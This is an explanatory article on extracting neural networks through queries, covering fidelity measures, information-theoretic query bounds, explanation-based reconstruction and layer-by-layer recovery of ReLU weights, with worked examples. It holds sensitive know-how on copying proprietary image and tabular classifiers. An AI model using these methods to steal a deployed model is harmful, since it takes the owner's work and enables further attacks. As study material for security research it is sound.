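# How architecture, depth and dataset complexity affect the extraction of neural networks through queries

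## What it means to extract a model through queries

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without being able to look inside it. Companies often train a neural network, keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an interface. A customer might upload a photograph and get back a word such as "truck", perhaps with a confidence score. Each answer carries a little information about the network, and a customer who collects enough answers can build something that behaves much like the original. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described this problem for the paid prediction services of the time in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Google's service then charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

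The network under attack is the *target model* (also called the "victim"), and the copy is the *substitute model* (also called the "surrogate" or "stolen model"). A *query* is one input sent to the target, together with the output it returns. An attacker seems to learn more per query about the behaviour of some targets than others, and researchers disagree about why.

### Training a copy, and solving for the weights

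Training a substitute is much like training any other network, except that the target labels the data instead of a human annotator. The copier collects unlabelled inputs, sends them to the target and records the answers. The copier then picks a network and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps to bring its outputs closer to the recorded answers. The usual measure of the gap on one input is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the target's score for class k and qₖ is the substitute's. The substitute can have a different architecture from the target, and its weights need not resemble the target's. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarks meant to survive extraction, still describes the attack this way, so the basic method has changed little in a decade.

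Solving for the weights takes algebra instead of training. The simplest case is logistic regression, which has one weight per input feature and one constant. It turns an input x with d features into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Rearranged, this becomes ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one such equation, so d + 1 random inputs will almost always determine the whole model. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used this method on a digit classifier they had placed on Amazon's service. After 650 queries and 70 seconds, they had a copy that matched it on every input they tested.

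*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter. The copier also has to know the architecture beforehand. Deep networks need a more elaborate version of the method. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) developed one that, for some networks, produces a copy whose outputs differ from the target's by less than 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but about a billionth of inputs.

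Extraction can at best recover one member of a large set of equivalent networks, because no number of queries can distinguish networks that compute the same function. For example, many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights.

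### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The standard for a good copy depends on the copier's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and later researchers have largely kept them.

*Functional equivalence* is the most demanding: the copy must agree with the target on every possible input, including images of pure noise that no customer would ever send. *Fidelity* asks for agreement only on inputs of a kind the copier cares about, usually a test set from the target's own task. *Task accuracy* ignores the target's opinions and asks how often the copy gives the correct label. Write t(x) for the target's label, s(x) for the substitute's and y for the correct one. On a test set of N inputs, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

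task accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ)]

The two differ because targets make mistakes. For example, a target might classify ten photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and get the last two wrong.

| Model | Photographs labelled wrongly | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9, 10 | 80% | (not applicable) |
| Substitute A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Substitute B | none | 100% | 80% |
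| Substitute C | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |

B is the best classifier but a worse copy than A. A and C have the same accuracy, yet C disagrees with the target on four photographs out of ten. If the target has accuracy a and the substitute has accuracy b, fidelity can lie anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − |a − b|. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, fidelity can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so one can tell rather little about how faithful a copy is from its accuracy alone. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) adds a third measure, *joint accuracy*, which is the share of inputs that the target and the substitute both label correctly. It is 80% for A and B, and 60% for C.

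Someone who only wants to stop paying for the service would prefer B. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains that someone planning a further attack would prefer A. For example, an attacker looking for slightly altered images that fool the target can search for them at leisure on A, because it shares the target's errors.

A copy made by training has limited fidelity, however many queries the copier makes. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, using the target's exact training data, procedure and random seeds. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of the test set, because graphics processors introduce tiny variations. On random noise, agreement was 65.7%. Measured fidelity therefore depends on the test inputs, so a fidelity figure should be reported with its test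 set. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber later found that copies reproduce a target's correct labels much more reliably than its mistakes.

### What the copier receives and what the copier sends

Some interfaces return a *hard label*, which is only the name of the chosen class. Others return a *probability output*, a score for every class (cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05), or scores for only some classes, such as the top five. A few expose logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes its probabilities. Scores help an attacker because they indicate how near an input lies to the *decision boundary*, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes, while a hard label shows only which side the input is on. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks without scores needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks, which used them.

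Probabilities also tend to produce better trained substitutes than hard labels do, though the evidence is less uniform. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, every earlier paper that compared the two kinds of answer got better substitutes from probabilities. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, reports a small exception. Its target model classified medical tissue images, and the queries came from other datasets, including one of everyday photographs. The substitute reached 40.15% accuracy from hard labels and 37.06% from probabilities. This is weak evidence against the other results because the difference is small and both substitutes were inaccurate, but it suggests that the advantage of probabilities can disappear when the queries look nothing like the target's training data.

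The *query budget* is the maximum number of inputs the copier may send. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found budgets ranging from under 10,000 to more than a million queries. They also warn that an attack may stop improving long before it reaches this limit. Budgets are also hard to compare because targets differ, and 50,000 queries may be far more than a digit classifier requires but too few for a network that separates a thousand kinds of object. Some researchers therefore divide the number of queries by the target's parameter count, and others by the size of its training set.

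The inputs themselves come from one of four sources:

- *Original data* comes from the same distribution as the target's training set.
- *Problem-domain data* shows the same kinds of thing but comes from elsewhere, such as a different collection of animal and vehicle photographs.
- *Non-problem-domain data* belongs to another task altogether.
- *Artificial data* comes from a generator, or is plain noise.

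The categories of query data are not clearly separated in practice. If a researcher trains the target on one half of a dataset and queries it with the other half, some papers classify the queries as original data and others as problem-domain data.

Extraction also depends on whether the copier's substitute model is *pre-trained*, meaning that it starts with weights already trained on another dataset, usually the large photograph collection ImageNet, instead of random ones. A pre-trained substitute can already recognise edges, textures and many objects before the copier sends any queries. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their review that researchers often don't report whether they used one.

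### Depth, width and the main architecture families

A neural network is a stack of layers, each applying a linear operation followed by a simple non-linear one such as the ReLU. *Depth* is the number of layers. *Width* is how many numbers each layer outputs or, in an image network, how many channels (filtered versions of the image). A ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions* and acts as a single linear function within each one. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the network's size.

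An *architecture family* is a group of networks with the same building blocks but different depth or width. For most of the 2010s, the standard block for images was the convolution, a small filter that applies the same few weights at every position in the picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, the first with large 11×11 filters. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) replaced the large filters with stacks of 3×3 ones. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same patch as a single 7×7 filter, with fewer weights and more non-linear steps. The resulting networks, known as VGG, have 11 to 19 layers.

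Adding layers beyond that depth stopped improving accuracy. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%, and did worse even on its own training images. The paper's *residual network*, or ResNet, adds each block's input back to its output, y = F(x) + x, so a block can pass its input through unchanged when it has nothing useful to add. These shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%, and the ResNet family extends to 152 layers. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *DenseNet*, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, concatenated instead of summed. This allows the layers to be very narrow. One 100-layer DenseNet for small images has 0.8 million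 parameters, while 16-layer VGG, built for larger images, has 138 million. Depth and size are separate properties, but a comparison that changes one often changes the other.

*Vision transformers* do not use convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into patches, treated the patches like words in a sentence, and applied self-attention, which lets each patch use information from every other patch. The network must learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into a convolution. When trained on ImageNet alone, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of similar size, and it caught up only when trained on 14 to 300 million images. The Base version has 12 layers of width 768, and the Large version has 24 layers of width 1,024.

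*ConvNeXt* is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer, with larger filters and fewer non-linear steps but no attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a 50-layer ResNet and first retrained it with the longer, more heavily augmented procedure used for transformers, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. After the redesign had added another 2.6 points, the network surpassed the accuracy of Swin, then a leading vision transformer. So about half of the apparent difference between convolutional networks and transformers came from the training procedure.

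### The datasets

Four image collections come up again and again.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 28×28, grey | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32, colour | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 100 | 32×32, colour | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | 1,000 | usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 1.28 million |

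MNIST is by far the easiest of the four datasets, and *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) recommends it for people who want to try out methods with little preparation. The ImageNet figures are for the version used in the annual recognition contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes.

*Dataset complexity* means how hard the classes are to separate, and studies measure it in different ways. The same 190-layer DenseNet had an error rate of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 17.2% on CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 is harder. But according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, 500 compared with about 5,000. Some of the difficulty may come from having more classes and some from having fewer examples of each.

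Research on extraction has mostly targeted models trained on simple datasets. Of the 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues, 38 attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, 21 on MNIST and only 8 on CIFAR-100. The most common target architecture was a 34-layer ResNet.

### Three possible causes

Architecture is the obvious possible explanation when one target is easier to copy than another. A deeper network may have a more complex decision boundary, which would take more queries to approximate. An architecture family's built-in assumptions about images might also make its networks easier to imitate, particularly for a substitute from the same family.

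The training data could equally be the cause. Any network needs a more complicated decision boundary to separate a hundred kinds of animals and objects than to separate ten digits, and a substitute model has to learn that boundary too.

The difference could instead come from the experiment: the kind of answers, the source of the queries, the query budget, pre-training, or how the copier trains the substitute. These effects can be very large. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues sent 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 target with 95.75% accuracy. Ordinary training on the answers gave a substitute with 53% accuracy, while MixMatch, a method that also learns from images the copier never sent to the target, gave 88%. Both substitutes were copies of the same target, so its architecture and training data can't explain the gap.

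## How many labels it takes to reconstruct a decision boundary

A good training method can learn far more from 250 answers than a poor one, but no method can extract more information than the answers contain, and a hard label contains very little. A complicated decision boundary takes more information to describe than a simple one, so a copier with a fixed query budget will usually copy it less accurately.

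### Counting the possible targets

Suppose a copier has a list of N different classifiers and knows that the target is one of them. The target sorts inputs into K classes, so one query has K possible answers, two queries have at most K² combinations of answers, and q queries have at most K^q. If K^q is smaller than N, at least two classifiers on the list must share a combination, and the copier can't tell them apart. To be sure of identifying the target, the copier needs K^q ≥ N, or

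q ≥ log N / log K

A hard label from a model with K classes provides at most log₂ K bits, where a bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. With two classes, distinguishing a million candidate boundaries therefore requires at least 20 queries. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't lower this minimum, because q queries still have only K^q possible combinations of answers.

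A target with more classes has more boundaries to find, but each label can also provide more information, up to 6.6 bits with 100 classes compared with 3.3 bits with 10. In practice, labels often provide much less. If nearly all the remaining candidates would call a photograph a cat, the copier learns almost nothing from the answer "cat".

When the query budget is too small, several substitute models still fit all the target's answers. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) points out that the set of possible substitutes can vary with the query strategy and budget, even for the same target.

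### Ten label changes or forty

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly a query budget can become inadequate. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into two classes. The copier may send 101 queries and knows that the points where the label changes are at least 0.02 apart.

The first 51 queries are spaced 0.02 apart from 0 to 1. This leaves 50 gaps, each with at most one label change. A gap contains a change if and only if the labels at its two ends differ.

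The copier uses the other 50 queries to keep halving the gaps that contain a change. Each query is at the midpoint of a gap, and the answer shows which half contains the change. After s halvings, the change lies within a stretch of width 0.02/2^s. If the copier guesses the middle of that stretch, the error is at most 0.01/2^s. The sum of these maximum errors is the largest possible share of the interval on which copy and target disagree.

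With 10 changes, each gets five halvings:

10 × 0.01/2⁵ = 10 × 0.0003125 ≈ 0.003

With 40 changes, there are only enough queries to halve ten of the gaps twice and the other thirty once:

10 × 0.01/2² + 30 × 0.01/2 = 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.175

For comparison, the copier could instead have put all 101 queries on a finer grid, with points 0.01 apart.

| How the copier spends 101 queries | Worst-case error, 10 changes | Worst-case error, 40 changes |
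|---|---|---|
| All on an even grid | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 51 on a grid, 50 on halving | 0.003 | 0.175 |

Four times as many changes produce 56 times the error. Halving helps a lot with the simple target but barely helps with the complicated one, because too few queries are left for much halving.

The difference is much smaller if the error is fixed instead of the budget. To reduce the error for 40 changes to 0.003, the copier needs seven halvings per change, or 51 + 280 = 331 queries, which is only 3.3 times the original budget. Two researchers studying the same pair of targets could therefore report a 56-fold difference in error or a threefold difference in queries, depending on whether they fixed the budget or the error.

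No other scheme could have done the job of the halving stage with fewer queries. Five halvings place a change in one of 32 slots, so ten changes have up to 32¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ possible arrangements. By the counting bound, distinguishing them takes at least 50 two-class labels.

### More input dimensions

The decision boundary is a set of separate points on a line, a curve in a square and a surface in a cube. To trace a curve across a square to within ε, the copier can cut the square into 1/ε columns and use halving in each one. In d dimensions there are (1/ε)^(d−1) columns. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 columns in two dimensions, 10,000 in three and 10¹⁸ in ten.

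A smooth boundary takes fewer columns because the copier can interpolate between them. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) uses this method and proves a lower bound on the number of queries that any learner choosing its own queries needs when the labeller is not fully reliable. The bound contains the factor (1/ε)^((d−1)/γ), where γ is larger for smoother boundaries. Smoothness therefore reduces the exponent, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with the dimension d.

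Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* that a grid with 100 points along each axis needs 100ⁿ points in n dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, so covering the grid would take 100⁷⁸⁴ queries, which nobody could send. People can still copy image classifiers because researchers usually measure fidelity on real images, which fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. The substitute's architecture and any pre-training also make many conceivable boundaries unlikely before the first query. N in the counting bound is therefore much smaller than the dimension suggests.

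### Weights, depth and the VC dimension

Many copying attacks are passive, meaning the copier chooses every query before seeing any answers. Learning theory uses the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, to bound the number of labels these attacks need. For a neural network, the class contains every network with the same architecture, whatever its weights.

There are 2^m ways to give each of m inputs one of two labels. The class *shatters* the m inputs if, for every one of those labellings, some setting of the weights produces it. The VC dimension, D, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, take the classifiers on a line that label everything to the right of some cut point "yes" and everything to the left "no". They can give a single input either label, but given two inputs, they can't label the left one "yes" and the right one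 "no", so D = 1.

Suppose the class contains the target, and the copier draws queries at random from the same distribution on which fidelity will be measured. Then, up to a constant factor, this many labels are enough to bring disagreement below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

(D/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ)

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible D for a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. With the number of weights fixed, doubling the depth roughly doubles the bound. Weights near the input also raise the bound more than weights near the output.

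D is a property of the class the copier searches, so it is the same for every target in that class. A network trained on digits gets the same bound as one with the same architecture trained on animals, so the bound can't explain any effect of the training data. It also doesn't show that deeper targets are harder to copy, because a deep target may compute something simple enough for a shallow substitute. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones, but Telgarsky constructed deep networks that much shallower ones can approximate only with exponentially more units.

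The lower bound also depends on unusual networks, in which Bartlett and colleagues write the desired labels into the binary digits of the weights. The first layer selects one of these weights, and the later layers extract its digits. Extra depth increases D because a deeper network can extract more digits. There is little reason to expect training on photographs to produce such weights.

The VC bound covers the worst target in the class and poorly predicts how many labels an ordinary one needs. A fully connected network for MNIST with three hidden layers of 64 units has about 59,000 weights, which makes WL·log₂ W about 3.8 million before multiplying by the unknown constant. Yet fully connected networks routinely reach at least 95% accuracy on MNIST after training on 60,000 images.

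### How complex trained networks are

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted linear regions to measure how much of this potential complexity ReLU networks have in practice. In principle, each unit in a new layer could split every existing region, so the count can grow exponentially with depth. One known construction uses 3n + 4 units to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, or over a million from 64 units. Adding a little random noise to its weights removes most of the teeth.

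They proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions. The networks had about one region per unit at the start of training and stayed close to that throughout. At that rate, a network with three layers of 64 units would have roughly 192 regions along a line, while the theoretical maximum is 2¹⁹².

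This limits the number of label changes too. Inside one linear region, the difference between two class scores changes at a constant rate along the line, so it can cross zero at most once. A two-class network with 192 regions along a line can have at most 192 label changes there, however many layers its units are in. The real number is probably much lower, because most region borders are not decision boundaries. (Methods that solve for a ReLU network's exact weights look for region borders, whereas a copier who trains a substitute needs only the decision boundary.)

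*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, published later that year by the same two researchers, extended the result to higher dimensions. For n input dimensions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T × number of units)ⁿ/n!, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. On flat slices through MNIST's input space, the researchers counted about half the square of the number of units, or about 18,000 regions for 192 units. The number stayed near its starting value even when they trained networks on random labels, a task where extra regions would help.

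If the input has more dimensions than the network has units, the theorem's bound is 2^units, the same as the worst case, so the evidence for small networks on 784-pixel images comes from lines and slices. The theorem also excludes networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) adds that networks with low-dimensional internal representations tend to have fewer regions near the data. Training may push networks in that direction, but how it would do so is an open problem.

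Two groups measured the decision boundary itself in 2026. Burfitt and colleagues estimated its area by sampling points and checking whether a tiny step could change the label. The more points lie this close to the boundary, the larger it is. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries, but fully connected networks did not show this pattern consistently.

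In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 test images were from the decision boundaries of several networks, and how sharply those boundaries curved. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, moved the boundaries further from the images and made them flatter.

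If boundary geometry determines how many queries a copy takes, these results suggest that two networks with the same architecture could differ considerably in how easy they are to copy. This is an inference, since both groups studied accuracy, robustness and interpretability, not extraction. It is consistent with *MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose bound on the disagreement between target and substitute includes a term that grows with the target's complexity.

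### What adaptive queries save

Halving is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) showed that any active learning algorithm that can make up its own inputs is also an extraction attack, and needs the same number of queries.

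Adaptive queries reduce the number of labels needed most for a *halfspace*, a classifier whose boundary is a single flat cut through d-dimensional space. To reach error ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε labels from random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, but only about d·log(1/ε) from adaptive queries, under some assumptions about the data. For 100 dimensions and a 1% error, that is 10,000 labels compared with roughly 660, ignoring constant factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could extract most halfspaces with Amazon queries that cost nine cents at the time.

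They also attacked kernel support vector machines, an older type of classifier that can have curved boundaries. They trained a substitute on random queries, generated a batch of random points, and queried the one closest to the substitute's boundary. Then they retrained it and repeated the process. This was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the adaptive method that Tramèr and colleagues had used.

Adaptive queries save much less when the boundary is complicated relative to the budget, as the 40-change example showed. They also don't help until the copier has found two inputs with different labels to search between. Suppose a target gives the label "fox" only on a stretch of inputs 0.001 wide, at an unknown position. A random query has a one in a thousand chance of landing there. Until one does, every answer is the same, so the copier learns almost nothing about where to look next. The interval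 example avoided this problem by assuming a minimum spacing of 0.02, but a real network comes with no such guarantee.

Misleading answers can also defeat an adaptive copier, who relies on each answer to choose the next query. Flipping a small, constant share of the answers at random offered little protection, raising the cost of extracting a halfspace from $0.09 to $3.65. A defence that altered answers according to the query worked better against existing active learning algorithms. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that it didn't stop ordinary passive learning, which a copier could use instead.

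None of these guarantees extends to deep networks in general. Jagielski and Papernot report a proof that functionally equivalent extraction is hard for worst-case neural networks, so an attack can save many labels only when the target is easier to extract than the worst case.

### Why explanations reveal more than labels

Some services explain their decisions, and an explanation can contain far more information than a label. One common explanation is the gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each input feature. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so a single query reveals every weight.

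*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer of h units and d inputs. Such a network has dh + h parameters. An ordinary query returns one real-valued output, which is more informative than a hard label, and the copier needs on the order of dh such queries. A gradient contains d numbers, which reduces the minimum to about h queries. The paper's algorithm comes close to this, using on the order of h·log h queries, provided that the units' incoming weights are linearly independent. It uses binary search to find two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives, up to sign and scale, the incoming weights of the unit that switched on or off between the points.

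They also trained substitutes to match gradients as well as outputs, and measured accuracy.

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same convolutional design, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger CIFAR-10 targets, an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy by only about a factor of ten. The last two rows of the table help separate the effect of data from that of architecture, because the two targets had the same design apart from input size. The CIFAR-10 target took ten times as many queries with either kind of answer. However, the experiment measured how well the substitutes classified images, and they may have needed more queries simply because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

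A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $10,000 higher". The altered input lies right next to the boundary, so the copier doesn't have to search for the boundary by halving. The explanation also shows which way the boundary faces, because Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the straight line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. One explanation is therefore enough to reconstruct a linear classifier. If only rejected applicants get explanations, the copier may need a few attempts to find an input that the target rejects.

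Curved boundaries still take many queries to reconstruct. For a smooth boundary that encloses a convex region in d dimensions, the expected error after n counterfactuals shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)). Halving the error takes twice as many queries in 3 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in 21.

For ReLU networks, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. The copier then needs one counterfactual in every cell that the boundary crosses. If there are k such cells, and a random query has at least probability v of producing a counterfactual in any given one, then

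P(success after n queries) ≥ 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

With k = 100 cells and v = 0.001, about 7,600 queries guarantee a 95% chance of success. With ten times as many cells, each a tenth as likely to receive a counterfactual, the same guarantee takes about 99,000 queries. The number of cells grows with the area of the boundary, which Burfitt and colleagues measured.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares the number of queries needed to extract a decision tree exactly with the minimum an omniscient attacker would need. But *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many kinds of model, the number of queries needed for a complete extraction is still unknown.

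Dissanayake and Dutta also tested their method on small networks trained on four tables of personal data, on subjects such as income and credit. With 400 queries, their substitutes reached 94% to 99% fidelity on test data. Giving the substitute a hidden layer that the target lacked changed fidelity by at most two percentage points. In another experiment, they varied how strongly they penalised large weights while training the target, and kept the substitutes' design fixed. A stronger penalty generally makes a network's output change more gradually with its input, and the targets whose output changed more gradually were easier to extract. Architecture can't account for that result, because the targets differed in how they were trained.

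## Recovering exact weights from ReLU networks of increasing depth

Depth affects extraction most clearly when the copier solves for a network's weights instead of training a substitute. These attacks recover one layer at a time, so each extra layer adds a step that can fail. Most of them target *fully connected* networks, in which each neuron (a single ReLU unit) receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Researchers describe the shape of such a network by listing its layer sizes, so a 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

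### How a bend reveals a neuron

A neuron computes w·x + b, where x is its input, w its weights and b its bias, and then applies the ReLU to the result. The network's output therefore changes at a constant rate until some neuron's w·x + b crosses zero, when the neuron switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly. An input where this happens is a *critical point* of the neuron.

Suppose the target has one input and two neurons:

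f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(3 − x) + 1

The copier knows this design but none of the numbers. Queries at 0 and 0.1 return 7 and 6.8, so the output there follows the line 7 − 2x. Queries at 3.9 and 4 return 18.4 and 19, which gives the line 6x − 5. If there were only one bend in between, it would be where the two lines meet, at x = 1.5 with an output of 4. But a query at 1.5 returns 7, so there is more than one bend.

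The copier then queries the middle of the interval at 2 and 2.1 and gets 9 and 9.4, which gives the line 4x + 1. This line meets the first one at x = 1 and the last one at x = 3. Queries at those two points return exactly the predicted heights, 5 and 13, so the copier has found both bends with nine queries.

The slope rises by 6 at x = 1, so the first neuron contributes either 6·ReLU(x − 1) or 6·ReLU(1 − x). Both bend by the same amount at the same place, and they differ only in which side the neuron is active on. Similarly, the second neuron contributes either 2·ReLU(x − 3) or 2·ReLU(3 − x). The copier can test the four combinations against the slope at the far left:

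| First neuron active | Second neuron active | Predicted slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| right of 1 | right of 3 | 0 |
| right of 1 | left of 3 | −2 |
| left of 1 | right of 3 | −6 |
| left of 1 | left of 3 | −8 |

The measured slope was −2, so the second row is correct. The constant must then be 1 to give f(0) = 7. The copy is 6·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(3 − x) + 1, which is the same function as the target even though its weights differ.

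With several inputs, the copier also has to find how a neuron's weights compare with one another. From a critical point x*, the copier takes a small step of size ε forwards and backwards along input i (eᵢ is the direction of that input). If the neuron's output affects f with weight a, then

f(x* + εeᵢ) + f(x* − εeᵢ) − 2f(x*) = aε|wᵢ|

All the other neurons cancel out, because they act linearly over such a short distance. If the result is 6 for one input and 3 for another, the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step along both inputs at once gives 9 if the two weights have the same sign and 3 if they have opposite signs. The copier now has the neuron's *signature*, its weights up to an unknown scale and an overall sign. The sign matters, but the scale doesn't, because the next layer can compensate for it.

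### Why later layers are harder

Once the copier knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the rest of the target as a network with one fewer layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed why this is possible in principle at any depth. The critical points of a first-layer neuron form a flat surface in input space. The surface of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses that of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two surfaces cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if the neurons are in neighbouring layers, the angle of the bend reveals the weight connecting them. They proved that this information determines the architecture and all the weights of almost any ReLU network, provided that the surfaces of every two connected neurons cross.

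In practice, several problems get worse with depth. The attacker has to determine the sign of every neuron in a layer before recovering the next layer, because a neuron with the wrong sign is active when it should be off and passes the wrong values forward.

The copier also has less control over deeper layers. In the first layer, the copier can change one input at a time, but a deeper layer receives only what the earlier layers pass on. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues measured this in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), using a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Small changes around a typical input could move the first layer's output in about 127 independent directions, the second layer's in 80, and the outputs of the fourth and later layers in only 68.

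At a typical critical point, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are off, so the weights attached to them have no visible effect. The copier has to find other critical points of the same neuron and merge the partial signatures. Some neurons almost never switch on, so their critical points are hard to find.

Rounding errors also accumulate from layer to layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second and could make the third impossible to recover. The attack therefore refines each layer before moving on to the next.

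### Two and three hidden layers

Rolnick and Körding tested their method on small networks, some untrained, some trained on MNIST and some trained to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The number of queries for the first layer grew in proportion to its number of neurons.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* greatly reduced the cost in 2020. For a 10-10-10-1 network, it used about 66,000 queries where Rolnick and Körding's method needed 4.2 million. On a 10-20-20-1 network, the older method failed in ten attempts. These are the main results for the new attack:

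| Shape | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million | 30 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |

The paper gives 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but the layer sizes give 620. The deeper networks took more queries per parameter, except that the three-layer network took fewer than two of the two-layer ones. The deeper networks also had far fewer inputs and narrower layers, so these results can't show how much depth affected the number of queries per parameter.

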